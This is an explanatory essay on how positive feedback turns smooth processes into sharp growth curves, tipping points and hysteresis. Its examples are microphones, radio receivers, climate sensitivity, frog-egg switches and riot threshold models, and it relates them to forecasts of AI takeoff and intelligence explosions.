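# Positive feedback and abrupt takeoff: how smooth processes produce sharp growth curves, and what this implies for AI

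## Feedback, growth rates and three meanings of "abrupt"

In positive feedback, a change in some quantity passes through a loop of causes and adds to itself. Bacteria divide, and the new bacteria divide in turn. Bank customers who hear of withdrawals withdraw their own money, and others then hear of those withdrawals. Every part of such a loop can behave smoothly while the whole produces something that looks like an explosion, so the subject comes up wherever people study sudden change, including in physics, biology and economics. Since the 1960s it has also come up in forecasts of artificial intelligence, because AI that helps to build better AI would form such a loop.

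A familiar example of positive feedback is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and part of it returns to the microphone. Suppose that 80% of the sound's strength returns from each trip. A cough of strength 100 comes back as 80, then 64, then 51, and fades. If the microphone is closer, so that 125% returns, the same cough grows from 100 to 125, 156 and 195, and soon becomes a squeal. Engineers call the share that returns from each trip the loop gain, and a sound grows when this is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. The squeal stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output, because the loop then returns only as much as it received.

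"Positive" refers to the sign of the returning change, not to whether the change is good. In negative feedback, the returning change has the opposite sign and counteracts the original change, as when a sound engineer lowers the volume each time the sound rises. Positive feedback doesn't always cause runaway growth. The 80% loop is positive feedback, but it only makes the cough last longer before the sound dies out.

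### Growth rates and three common curves

The absolute growth rate is the amount added per unit of time, and the percentage growth rate is that amount divided by the present size. A village of 1,000 people that gains 50 in a year has grown by 5%. A city of a million that gains 5,000 has grown by only 0.5%, though it added a hundred times as many people. The percentage rate determines how long the quantity will take to double if the rate holds. For modest rates, this doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, which gives about 14 years for the village and 140 for the city.

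Three curves that all begin at 10 show how far apart growth can go.

| Step | Linear (adds 10) | Exponential (doubles) | Logistic (ceiling of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 139 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 244 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 393 |
| 7 | 80 | 1,280 | 564 |
| 8 | 90 | 2,560 | 721 |
| 9 | 100 | 5,120 | 838 |
| 10 | 110 | 10,240 | 912 |

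Linear growth has a constant absolute rate. If A is the quantity and t is time, then dA/dt = c, where dA/dt is the rate at which A changes and c is a fixed number. The percentage rate keeps falling, from 100% in the first step of the table to 10% in the last.

A quantity A grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate is constant, so that dA/dt = kA. Then A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting size, and the doubling time is ln 2/k, or roughly 0.69/k. This is the simplest form of self-reinforcing growth, since doubling A doubles the rate at which it grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, illustrates it with an animal population, for which k is the birth rate minus the death rate. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially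 and take about 70 years to double.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve given by dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth stops. In the table, the largest gain, 171, comes between steps 6 and 7, when the quantity passes half its ceiling, although the percentage growth rate has been falling since the start.

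The exponential and logistic columns are nearly the same for the first few steps. At step 3 they are 80 and 75, a gap that a measurement error of 10% would hide. By step 10 the exponential is eleven times the logistic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that an exponential is often a good model for the start of a process that turns out to be an S-curve, because some additional effect, such as overcrowding, starts very small and comes to dominate. Someone with only the early data can therefore estimate the growth rate fairly well while knowing almost nothing about the ceiling.

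### Three things called abrupt

People apply the word "abrupt" to at least three different shapes, and positive feedback can have a hand in all of them.

One meaning is a steep but continuous rise, in which the quantity passes through every intermediate value. The logistic curve above takes a little over six steps to go from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths. This rise looks gradual on a plot that covers ten steps and almost vertical on one that covers a thousand. The horizontal axis can also show something other than time, such as the setting of a dial. The response might barely change over most of the dial's range and then change a great deal over a few degrees. If the dial is turned back, the response retraces its path.

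"Abrupt" can also describe a jump between two stable states. If you press on a light switch with slowly increasing force, the lever hardly moves and then snaps over, because it can rest in either of two positions but nowhere between them. The spring inside sets the speed of the snap, which barely depends on how slowly you press. When you lift your finger, the lever stays in its new position, and moving it back takes a push the other way. The force at which the old position gives way is a tipping point, and the failure to return is hysteresis. A plot of the lever's resting position against the force has a gap in it, however finely you vary the force.

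The remaining shape is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date before which it rises beyond any limit. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), quotes an example that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so an endless series of doublings fits within that period. After ten doublings, speed has risen 1,024-fold and less than a day and a half remains. Exponential growth with a doubling time of two years would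 take twenty years to produce the same increase.

No physical quantity reaches infinity. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics set limits, and according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one in the field expects a real infinity. The model must stop describing the world before the predicted date. The period of interest is the one before the model fails, when the quantity may pass through an enormous range of values in a short time.

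Any of these shapes can look like a cliff on a suitably drawn graph, so percentage growth rates are a better guide to telling them apart. On the logistic curve, the rate falls even while the curve is at its steepest. In Yudkowsky's example, it doubles each time speed doubles. A switch may show hardly any growth before it snaps, so a record of the lever's position would give little warning.

### Why forecasters of AI care

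The link to AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that this machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers spells out why the process would repeat. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one than the best that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. The argument, if sound, gives a sequence of machines each more intelligent than the last, but it doesn't determine how large the gains are or how long each one takes.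 If intelligence had a numerical scale, a machine that started at 100 and gained 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, would keep improving without ever reaching 120. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals would give exponential growth, and the same gains at intervals that shrink by a fixed fraction would give a vertical asymptote. Most of what a forecaster wants to know therefore depends on numbers that Good's reasoning leaves open. The research group AI Impacts makes this point in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), which argues that positive feedback loops are common in the world but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate it.

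### Fast and discontinuous are different claims

In mathematics, a curve is continuous if, roughly speaking, a small enough change along the horizontal axis makes only a small change in height. There is no limit on how steep it can be. If the microphone in the earlier example is 3.4 metres from the loudspeaker, sound takes about a hundredth of a second to cross the gap. With 125% returning from each trip, the sound grows a thousandfold in 31 trips, or about a third of a second. Each trip adds only a quarter to the previous level, but the sound grows too fast for anyone to turn the volume down in time.

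AI Impacts makes a similar point about an intelligence explosion. It would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, but if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it might not notice the difference. Writers on takeoff, the passage from AI roughly as capable as people to AI far more capable, often contrast "continuous" with "discontinuous" takeoff. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* warns that these terms do not refer to the mathematical property, since a continuous function can describe even the most extreme scenario.

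Instead, they mean something closer to surprise. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate questions and defines continuity by whether people could have extrapolated the pattern of progress. By this definition, capability that doubles every week along a well-established curve is fast and continuous, while a field that advances slowly for decades and once gains fifteen years' worth of progress overnight is slow and discontinuous. Saying "slow" to mean "smooth" confuses the two questions. A forum post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word can also mislead people about timing, because in a smooth takeoff AI begins to speed up AI research early, so the takeoff may well finish sooner.

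AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a rough measure of surprise by counting how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive at once. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800, then 100 years of progress have come in 5, and the discontinuity is 95 years. The result depends on which curve one expected. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship shows eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years against a linear or exponential trend, but none above ten years against a hyperbolic trend through the same data. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend for those warships but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, depending on the measure of size. So a series of apparent jumps may be a single accelerating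 curve compared with the wrong baseline. It would be hard to explain every case that way. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons delivered, in one step, about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit weight.

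## How a feedback loop steepens a smooth response

The cough in the microphone example faded because only 80% of it returned from each trip. With a steady hum, the loudspeaker plays the new sound plus 80% of the hum from one trip ago, 64% from two trips ago, and so on. If the returning sound arrives in step with the new sound, these contributions add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the original, and the sound settles at that level. So a loop too weak to run away can still multiply a steady input several times.

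### The multiplier

Let x be the input to an amplifier, y its output, and G the amplification without feedback. A loop returns a share f of the output to the input, so the amplifier receives x + fy and

y = G(x + fy).

Collecting the y terms gives y(1 − Gf) = Gx, and therefore

y = Gx/(1 − Gf).

Without the loop the output would be Gx, so feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − Gf), where Gf is the loop gain. Adding up the signal's trips around the loop gives the same factor. The input contributes 1, its first return Gf, and its second (Gf)², and the series 1 + Gf + (Gf)² + … sums to 1/(1 − Gf) when the loop gain is positive and below 1.

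| Loop gain | Multiplier | Multiplier if the loop gain is 0.005 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 |

Raising the loop gain from 0 (no feedback) to 0.5 doubles the output, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.995. An error of 0.005 in measuring the loop gain therefore has little effect on the calculated output in the top rows of the table but a large effect in the bottom row.

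At a loop gain of 1, each trip around the loop adds as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, the series has no finite sum either, so the negative number the formula gives (−4 for a loop gain of 1.25) is meaningless. Researchers who model AI that improves AI look for a similar threshold.

### An S-curve with feedback

The amplifier above has the same G for every input. Many real responses are flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Take the share of guests at a party who are dancing, y, as the music improves, x. A convenient curve for this is the logistic function S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and has its steepest slope, 1/4, halfway up. If guests also respond to how many others are dancing, then

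y = S(x + fy),

where f is now the strength of that influence. When x changes by a small amount dx, the input to S changes by dx + f dy, so dy = S′(dx + f dy), where S′ is the slope of S. Rearranging gives the new slope:

dy/dx = S′/(1 − fS′).

This is the amplifier formula with S′ in place of G. The loop gain, fS′, varies along the curve because S′ does. For the logistic function, S′ = y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when half the guests are dancing and 0.09 when a tenth are.

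| f | Loop gain at the midpoint | Steepest slope | Change in x that takes y from 0.4 to 0.6 | Change in x that takes y from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | vertical | 0.01 | 1.2 |

Feedback steepens the curve most in the middle. At f = 3.6, the slope at the midpoint is ten times what it would be without feedback. When only a tenth of the guests are dancing, the loop gain is 0.32 and the slope is about one and a half times what it would be without feedback. Someone who had watched only the lower end would have seen a response a little steeper than expected, with very little to suggest the steep rise that follows.

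At f = 4 the curve is vertical, but only at one point (x = −2, y = 0.5). Raising x by 0.001 there takes y from 0.5 to about 0.557, more than 200 times as far as it would move without feedback. A push a thousand times weaker still moves y a tenth as far. Nothing in the system is discontinuous. The logistic function is smooth, the influence of the other dancers is proportional to their number, and y passes through every value on the way up and down. The curve folds back on itself, forcing y to jump, only when f exceeds 4.

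### Radio receivers close to a loop gain of 1

Radio engineers used this multiplier deliberately. Early vacuum tubes were expensive and amplified weakly, but in 1912 Edwin Armstrong found a way to get far more amplification from a single tube. He realised that the original radio signal was still present in the tube's output circuit, where most people believed only audible frequencies remained, and that it could be fed back to the input. *Some Recent Developments In The Audion Receiver* (1915) describes two ways to reinforce the oscillations at the input of the audion, an early tube. One couples the output circuit to the input circuit. The other puts a large coil in the output circuit to tune it to the incoming signal. Engineers called the result a regenerative receiver.

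In one series of measurements at 7.2 megahertz, a tube with a gain of about 9 reached more than 7,000 with the feedback turned up almost as far as it would go. If the formula holds exactly, the loop gain was about 0.9987. A fall of about 0.0013 would have halved the amplification, and a rise of the same size would have made the circuit oscillate by itself. Users of these receivers had to readjust the feedback whenever they changed station, and movement of the antenna, or of a large object near it, could put the receiver out of tune. With too much feedback the receiver whistled, and it could also transmit, spoiling reception for people nearby.

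Feedback also sharpened the response to frequency. Suppose a tuned circuit passes a neighbouring station 10% more weakly than the wanted one. Without feedback, a listener would hear both. If the loop gain is 0.99 for the wanted station, it is about 0.89 for its neighbour, so feedback multiplies the wanted signal by 100 and the other by about 9. The wanted station now comes out about twelve times as strong as its neighbour. Feedback has turned a broad peak in the response into a narrow one without any change to the tuned circuit.

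As tubes became cheaper in the 1930s, designers moved to receivers that did not need a feedback loop close to oscillation. Three amplifier stages in series, each with a gain of 9, amplify a signal 729 times, and a 1% error in one stage changes the total by 1%. The same error in a loop with a gain of 0.99 can roughly halve the output or make the receiver squeal.

### From symmetric uncertainty to lopsided warming

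The climate has feedback loops too, and nobody can adjust them with a knob. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. With no feedback it would be about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight, and clouds change as well. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, treated all this as a single loop. If each degree of warming adds a fixed amount of further heating, then

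warming = 1.2°C/(1 − loop gain).

Most studies at the time put the most likely value between 2 and 4.5°C, which corresponds to a loop gain between 0.41 and 0.73.

When several feedbacks act together, their loop gains add up, and the total warming is more than the sum of what each would cause alone. One set of climate models that Roe and Baker used gave average loop gains of 0.31 for water vapour (together with a related change in how temperature falls with height), 0.22 for clouds and 0.09 for ice and snow. Acting separately, these would add about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1°C to the 1.2°C expected without feedbacks, for a total of about 2.2°C. Acting together, they have a loop gain of 0.62, and the warming is 3.2°C. The additional degree arises because heat trapped by water vapour also melts ice and alters clouds, and the resulting warming adds more water vapour.

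Roe and Baker then treated the loop gain as uncertain, using a bell curve centred on 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of studies of climate models. A gain of 0.65 gives 3.4°C of warming. A gain one standard deviation lower gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher gives 5.5°C. Two standard deviations lower gives 2.0°C, and two higher gives 13°C. Equal errors in the loop gain therefore have very unequal effects on the warming, so the distribution of warming is lopsided, with a long tail of high values. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, put the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of this distribution at 2.1, 3.4 and 8.6°C.

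For small errors, the uncertainty in the multiplier is the uncertainty in the loop gain times the multiplier squared, so a multiplier of 3 magnifies errors ninefold. Roe and Baker found that their formula fitted a distribution from thousands of climate model runs, and several others that researchers had reached by different methods. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many humped curves, but it does show that published estimates also have the skew.

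More pessimistically, they also argued that better knowledge of the individual processes would do little to narrow the range of warming. They did not expect the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give a very different range.

### The objections

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, accepted that the loop magnifies uncertainty but rejected the pessimism about reducing it. If the loop magnifies errors ninefold, halving the error in the loop gain should still roughly halve the error in the warming. In Roe and Baker's own numbers, halving the standard deviation of the gain from 0.13 to 0.065 narrows the middle half of the warming distribution from 2.7–4.6°C to 3.0–3.9°C.

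Hannart and colleagues traced the disagreement to Roe and Baker's measure of uncertainty, the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C. This probability does barely change, staying between 0.18 and 0.20 as the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but it is a poor measure of spread. As knowledge improves, some cases move out of that interval toward the middle of the distribution while others enter it from the extreme tail, and for a while these changes nearly cancel. Over the same range of standard deviations, the chance of more than 8°C of warming drops from about 12% to 2%. The objection is statistically sound, but a policymaker concerned specifically with warming of 4.5 to 8°C would still have found Roe and Baker's result unwelcome.

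Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, attacked the formula itself. It assumes that each degree of warming brings back the same amount of heating, however warm the planet already is. They added a term that grows with the square of the warming:

(1 − loop gain) × ΔT/λ₀ + a(ΔT)² = ΔR.

Here ΔT is the warming and ΔR is the extra heating, about 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide. λ₀ is the warming per watt per square metre without feedback, about 0.3°C, and a measures how far the response departs from a straight line. If a is zero, this is Roe and Baker's formula. If a is positive, the first term vanishes as the loop gain approaches 1, and the warming tends to a finite value, √(ΔR/a). The S-curve at f = 4 behaves similarly, with a response that is disproportionately large compared with the push but still finite.

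How much this matters depends on the size of a. A climate scientist's blog post, *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), called the argument elegant but pointed out that high sensitivity remains possible if the nonlinearity is small. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, collected values of a from published climate simulations and found that they typically lay between −0.06 and 0.06. Even at 0.06, a loop gain of 1 would mean about 8°C of warming, and negative values make the tail longer. Roe and Armour measured the skew by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. The ratio is 4.0 in the original model and 2.8 with a at 0.06. To make the distribution symmetric, a would have to be 20 times as large. So Zaliapin and Ghil were right that the infinity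 is an artefact, but most of the skew remains.

Zaliapin and Ghil objected in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* (2011) that these estimates of *a* left out part of the correct expression. They also stressed that the long tail depends on a broad, symmetric error in the loop gain, and that an error leaning towards low values would not produce it. Roe and Armour answered with a calculation that doesn't start from the loop gain. It divides the observed warming, 0.76 ± 0.11°C, by the net heating behind it, 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre, and scales the result up to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which gives 3.1°C. The heating was uncertain mainly because nobody knew how much haze particles had cooled the planet. If it was one standard deviation higher, the answer is 1.9°C, and if it was one lower, 8.0°C. The skew comes from dividing by an uncertain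 number that may be close to zero, as in 1/(1 − loop gain).

### What later estimates found

Roe and Baker's forecast held in 2013, when the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity widened from the 2–4.5°C of its 2007 report to 1.5–4.5°C. But their pessimism about research proved too strong in 2021, when Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, combined several lines of evidence to narrow the range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Their "very likely" range of 2–5°C is still lopsided, extending twice as far above the best estimate as below it. Several recent climate models exceed 5°C, according to *Climate Sensitivity Derived from First-Principles Temperature Feedback Circuits* (2026). Allan and colleagues trace the newer models' higher sensitivity to a cloud feedback only about 20% stronger than in the previous generation.

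Waiting for more data helps least when the loop gain is high. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) tested how well a simple climate model could recover a known climate sensitivity from artificial records of temperature and ocean heat generated with that value. With records up to 2100, the 5–95% range was 1.16°C wide when the true sensitivity was low, and still 2.9°C wide when it was about 5°C. But the model could estimate the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles, after a steady rise of 1% a year, to within 1.5% in every case. Most of this century's warming comes from the fast part of the climate's response, while high eventual warming depends on the deep ocean, which takes centuries to catch up.

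Even in the simplest loop, the eventual total can be hard to predict from the early contributions. Loops with gains of 0.9 and 0.99 have similar sums after five contributions, 4.1 and 4.9 times the input, but their final totals are 10 and 100 times the input.

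## Tipping points: when gradual change produces a jump

At f = 4, the curve for the party guests was vertical at a single point. If the guests influence each other more strongly than that, the curve bends back on itself, and some levels of music have more than one possible outcome. Take f = 6, so that

y = S(x + 6y),

where x is still the quality of the music and y the share of guests who are dancing. At x = −3, three values of y satisfy the equation: 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. The same music is compatible with an almost empty dance floor and with an almost full one.

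Suppose the guests look around once a minute and respond to the number dancing at that moment. If 45% are dancing, the share falls to 43, 39, 34, 28 and 21% over the next five minutes and eventually settles at 7%. If 55% are dancing, it rises to 57, 61, 66, 72 and 79%, and settles at 93%. The loop gain, 6y(1 − y), explains the difference. At y = 0.5 it is 1.5, so a small departure from an even split grows by half every minute. At 0.07 and 0.93 it is about 0.4, so a small departure shrinks by more than half every minute. The middle solution is therefore unstable, and a real party would not stay there for long. A system with two stable states under the same conditions is bistable.

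### The fold and the way back

The host now improves the music very slowly from x = −4 to x = −2, then makes it worse again at the same pace.

| Music (x) | Share dancing as the music improves | Share dancing as the music gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| −3.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| −3.4 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| −3.0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| −2.6 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| −2.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| −2.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

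As the music improves, the low state and the unstable middle state move towards each other. They meet at x ≈ −2.58, where 21% of the guests are dancing, and beyond that point neither exists. The only state left has about 96% of the guests dancing, so the floor fills even if the music gets no better. As the music gets worse, the high state lasts until x ≈ −3.42, where it meets the unstable state at 79%, and the floor then empties to 4%. These two values of x are the tipping points. Between them, the number of dancers depends on what happened earlier, which is called hysteresis.

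We can find both tipping points by solving the equation for x, which gives x = ln(y/(1 − y)) − 6y. The curve turns back where dx/dy is zero, which happens when the loop gain, 6y(1 − y), equals 1. A stable state disappears at exactly that point. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, because a plot of y against x folds over where the stable and unstable states meet.

The two tipping points coincide at f = 4, are 0.83 apart at f = 6, and are 2.1 apart at f = 8. At f = 8 the floor empties only when x falls to about −5.07. If the host's worst record is x = −5, the host can start the dancing but can't stop it by changing the record.

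A jump between two states can be slow. If the music stops improving 0.1 beyond the upper tipping point, the share of dancers takes about 8 minutes to climb from 21% to more than half. If it stops only 0.001 beyond, the climb takes about an hour and a half, because the loop gain stays close to 1 while the share slowly rises from 21%. For most of that time the party would look almost unchanged, and the host could still prevent the jump by playing slightly worse music. *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis* applies similar mathematics to a small plant's switch to flowering, where the stable states shift as the plant develops.

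### A switch in frog eggs

Frog eggs provide some of the clearest evidence that feedback can turn a gradual signal into a jump. An immature egg can stay in a stable state for months. The hormone progesterone makes it mature, and it either matures completely or not at all. Progesterone raises the amount of a protein called Mos. Mos activates another protein, MAPK, through an intermediate protein, and active MAPK leads the egg to make more Mos. A single egg contains about 180 billion MAPK molecules, according to the Ferrell Lab, the Stanford group that did much of this work, so it could in principle activate almost any fraction of them.

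In 1998, James Ferrell and Eric Machleder published a test of whether MAPK in a single egg responds to progesterone gradually or all at once. Swain Lab's *Positive feedback and bistability in MAP kinase pathways generates memory* reproduces the test for students. They first gave groups of eggs different doses of progesterone and found that the average activation of MAPK rose gradually with the dose. This could happen because every egg responded a little more to each higher dose, or because each egg switched fully on at its own threshold dose. To find out which, they measured 190 treated eggs one at a time. In every egg, MAPK was either more than 90% or less than 10% active.

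The Hill coefficient measures how steep such a response is. With a coefficient of 1, the stimulus must grow 81-fold to raise the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum. With a coefficient of 5 it must grow 2.4-fold, and with 42 it must grow by only 11%. The groups of eggs had a coefficient of about 1, while Ferrell and Machleder calculated a coefficient of at least 42 for single eggs.

The switch might have been somewhere between the hormone and Mos, with the later proteins only passing on the result. To check, the researchers injected Mos directly. Only one of 89 eggs ended up with an intermediate level of active MAPK, and the coefficient was about 35. They then repeated the injections with cycloheximide, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins and so breaks the loop from MAPK back to Mos. Many eggs settled at intermediate levels, and the coefficient fell to about 3. Cycloheximide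 stops the production of every other protein too, but extracts of crushed eggs, in which this loop doesn't operate, gave a similar coefficient of about 5. The chain of proteins has a moderately steep response without the feedback, and the feedback makes the response steep enough to act as a switch.

Ferrell and Machleder also calculated that without that moderate steepness, the "off" state would be unstable, because any trace of Mos would produce some MAPK activity, which would produce more Mos. In the real egg, the chain hardly responds to small amounts of Mos, so the loop gain is below 1 near the "off" state and small disturbances die out. A good switch needs a loop that is weak at low levels and strong in the middle, and the S-curve in the party example has the same property.

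A mature egg stays mature for many hours after researchers wash away the hormone progesterone. Cells constantly remove the phosphate groups that keep MAPK active, half of them within a few minutes, so something must keep replacing them. Wen Xiong and Ferrell identified the Mos feedback loop as the cause. When they blocked it, MAPK activation no longer outlasted the hormone. In *Eggs never forget* (LeBrasseur, 2003), Ferrell says the work adds biochemical detail to the idea of commitment.

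A simple model from Ferrell and colleagues shows why an egg can have no way back. If M is the concentration of Mos and P that of progesterone, both in nanomoles per litre, then

dM/dt = 0.2P + 40M⁵/(20⁵ + M⁵) − M.

The first term is the hormone's contribution, the second is the feedback, and the third is the breakdown of Mos. Without progesterone, M has stable states at 0 and about 38.5, with an unstable state at 20 between them. As P rises, the low state moves up and the unstable state moves down until they meet at P ≈ 46. M then climbs to about 49. When P returns to zero, M falls only to 38.5. The egg can't switch off again because P would have to fall to about −29, and a concentration can't be negative. Ferrell and colleagues measured the steepness of 5 but chose the values 0.2 and 40 for convenience, so the doses in this example are illustrative.

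Other switches in the same cells do turn off again. In extracts of frog eggs, the protein Cdk1, which starts cell division, turns on sharply when the concentration of another protein, cyclin, rises above about 70 nanomoles per litre. If researchers start with active Cdk1 and lower the cyclin, Cdk1 turns off at about 40. Between those values, the Ferrell Lab found that both the on and off states are stable, as in the middle rows of the party table.

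### One person in a crowd

The party guests follow a model of crowds that *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) introduced with the example of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the share of the crowd they must see rioting before they join in. If a share r is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose threshold is r or less. The function S(x + fy) is one possible F. Better music lowers every guest's threshold, and a larger f means the guests' thresholds are more alike.

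Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot stops at one person because nobody else will join after seeing a single rioter.

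Granovetter concluded that the outcome can be a very poor guide to what people in a crowd want. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as law-abiding citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The riot in this example is fragile, though. Each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1 throughout and a single gap in the thresholds stops the riot. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with equal numbers at every threshold. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In another 14%, one person riots alone. In simulations where friends influenced each other more than strangers did, the original crowd, which had produced 100 rioters, most often produced only one.

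In Granovetter's other example, the jump comes from a small change in the spread of thresholds rather than from one missing person. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they are tightly bunched, almost nobody is willing to start. As the standard deviation grows, more people have very low thresholds, and the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. This is a fold like the one at the party. The stable state with few rioters meets an unstable state at about six, and both disappear. The average threshold stays at 25 throughout, so someone who measured only the average couldn't explain the jump.

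Granovetter assumed these thresholds rather than measuring them, and in the simple version of his model everyone can see everyone else. The model proves that small differences between crowds can be enough to cause a large difference in behaviour, but it can't establish how often they do in real crowds.

### Slower recovery as a warning

The level of a bistable system may give little warning before it jumps. At x = −2.6, almost at the tipping point, only 18% of the party guests are dancing. The system's recovery from small disturbances is a better warning sign. Suppose a few extra guests get up to dance for a minute. The share of this disturbance that remains a minute later is the loop gain, which approaches 1 as the system nears the tipping point. Disturbances therefore take longer to fade, an effect called critical slowing down.

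| Music (x) | Share dancing | Loop gain | Minutes for a disturbance to shrink to a tenth | Variance compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| −3.0 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| −2.6 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 16 | 4.1 |
| −2.59 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 29 | 6.8 |

An observer doesn't have to disturb the party on purpose, because guests come and go at random. If these random disturbances stay the same size from minute to minute, slower recovery changes the record of how many people are dancing in two ways. Each count becomes more similar to the previous one, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. The counts also vary more widely, because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. The last column of the table shows this spread, measured as variance. An observer can detect both signs without a model of why people dance, so ecologists and climate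 scientists hoped to use them in systems they understood poorly.

Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for such signs in records of eight abrupt shifts in the ancient climate, including the one about 34 million years ago when the Earth left a long warm period and ice covered Antarctica. Autocorrelation rose before all eight. But because every record in the sample ended in an abrupt shift, researchers can use it to estimate only how often the warning fails to appear before a shift. Estimating how often the warning appears without a shift also requires records that contain no shift.

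*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and they monitored a neighbouring lake to rule out effects of the weather. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The comparison lake made this a strong test, as did the fact that the researchers caused the change themselves. But they knew in advance which lake to watch, and the signs appeared while the food web was already reorganising, which may have been too late for anyone who wanted to prevent the change altogether.

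Some jumps happen without any slowing down beforehand. At x = −3, the party is still far from its tipping point and recovers quickly from small disturbances. But if a large group arrives dancing and raises the share from 7% to more than 50%, the floor still fills, because the party has crossed the unstable state. A sudden, permanent change in the music has the same effect. In both cases, the record before the jump looks normal. Even when a system approaches its tipping point gradually, estimating autocorrelation requires a long record, and a system that changes quickly may jump before there is enough data.

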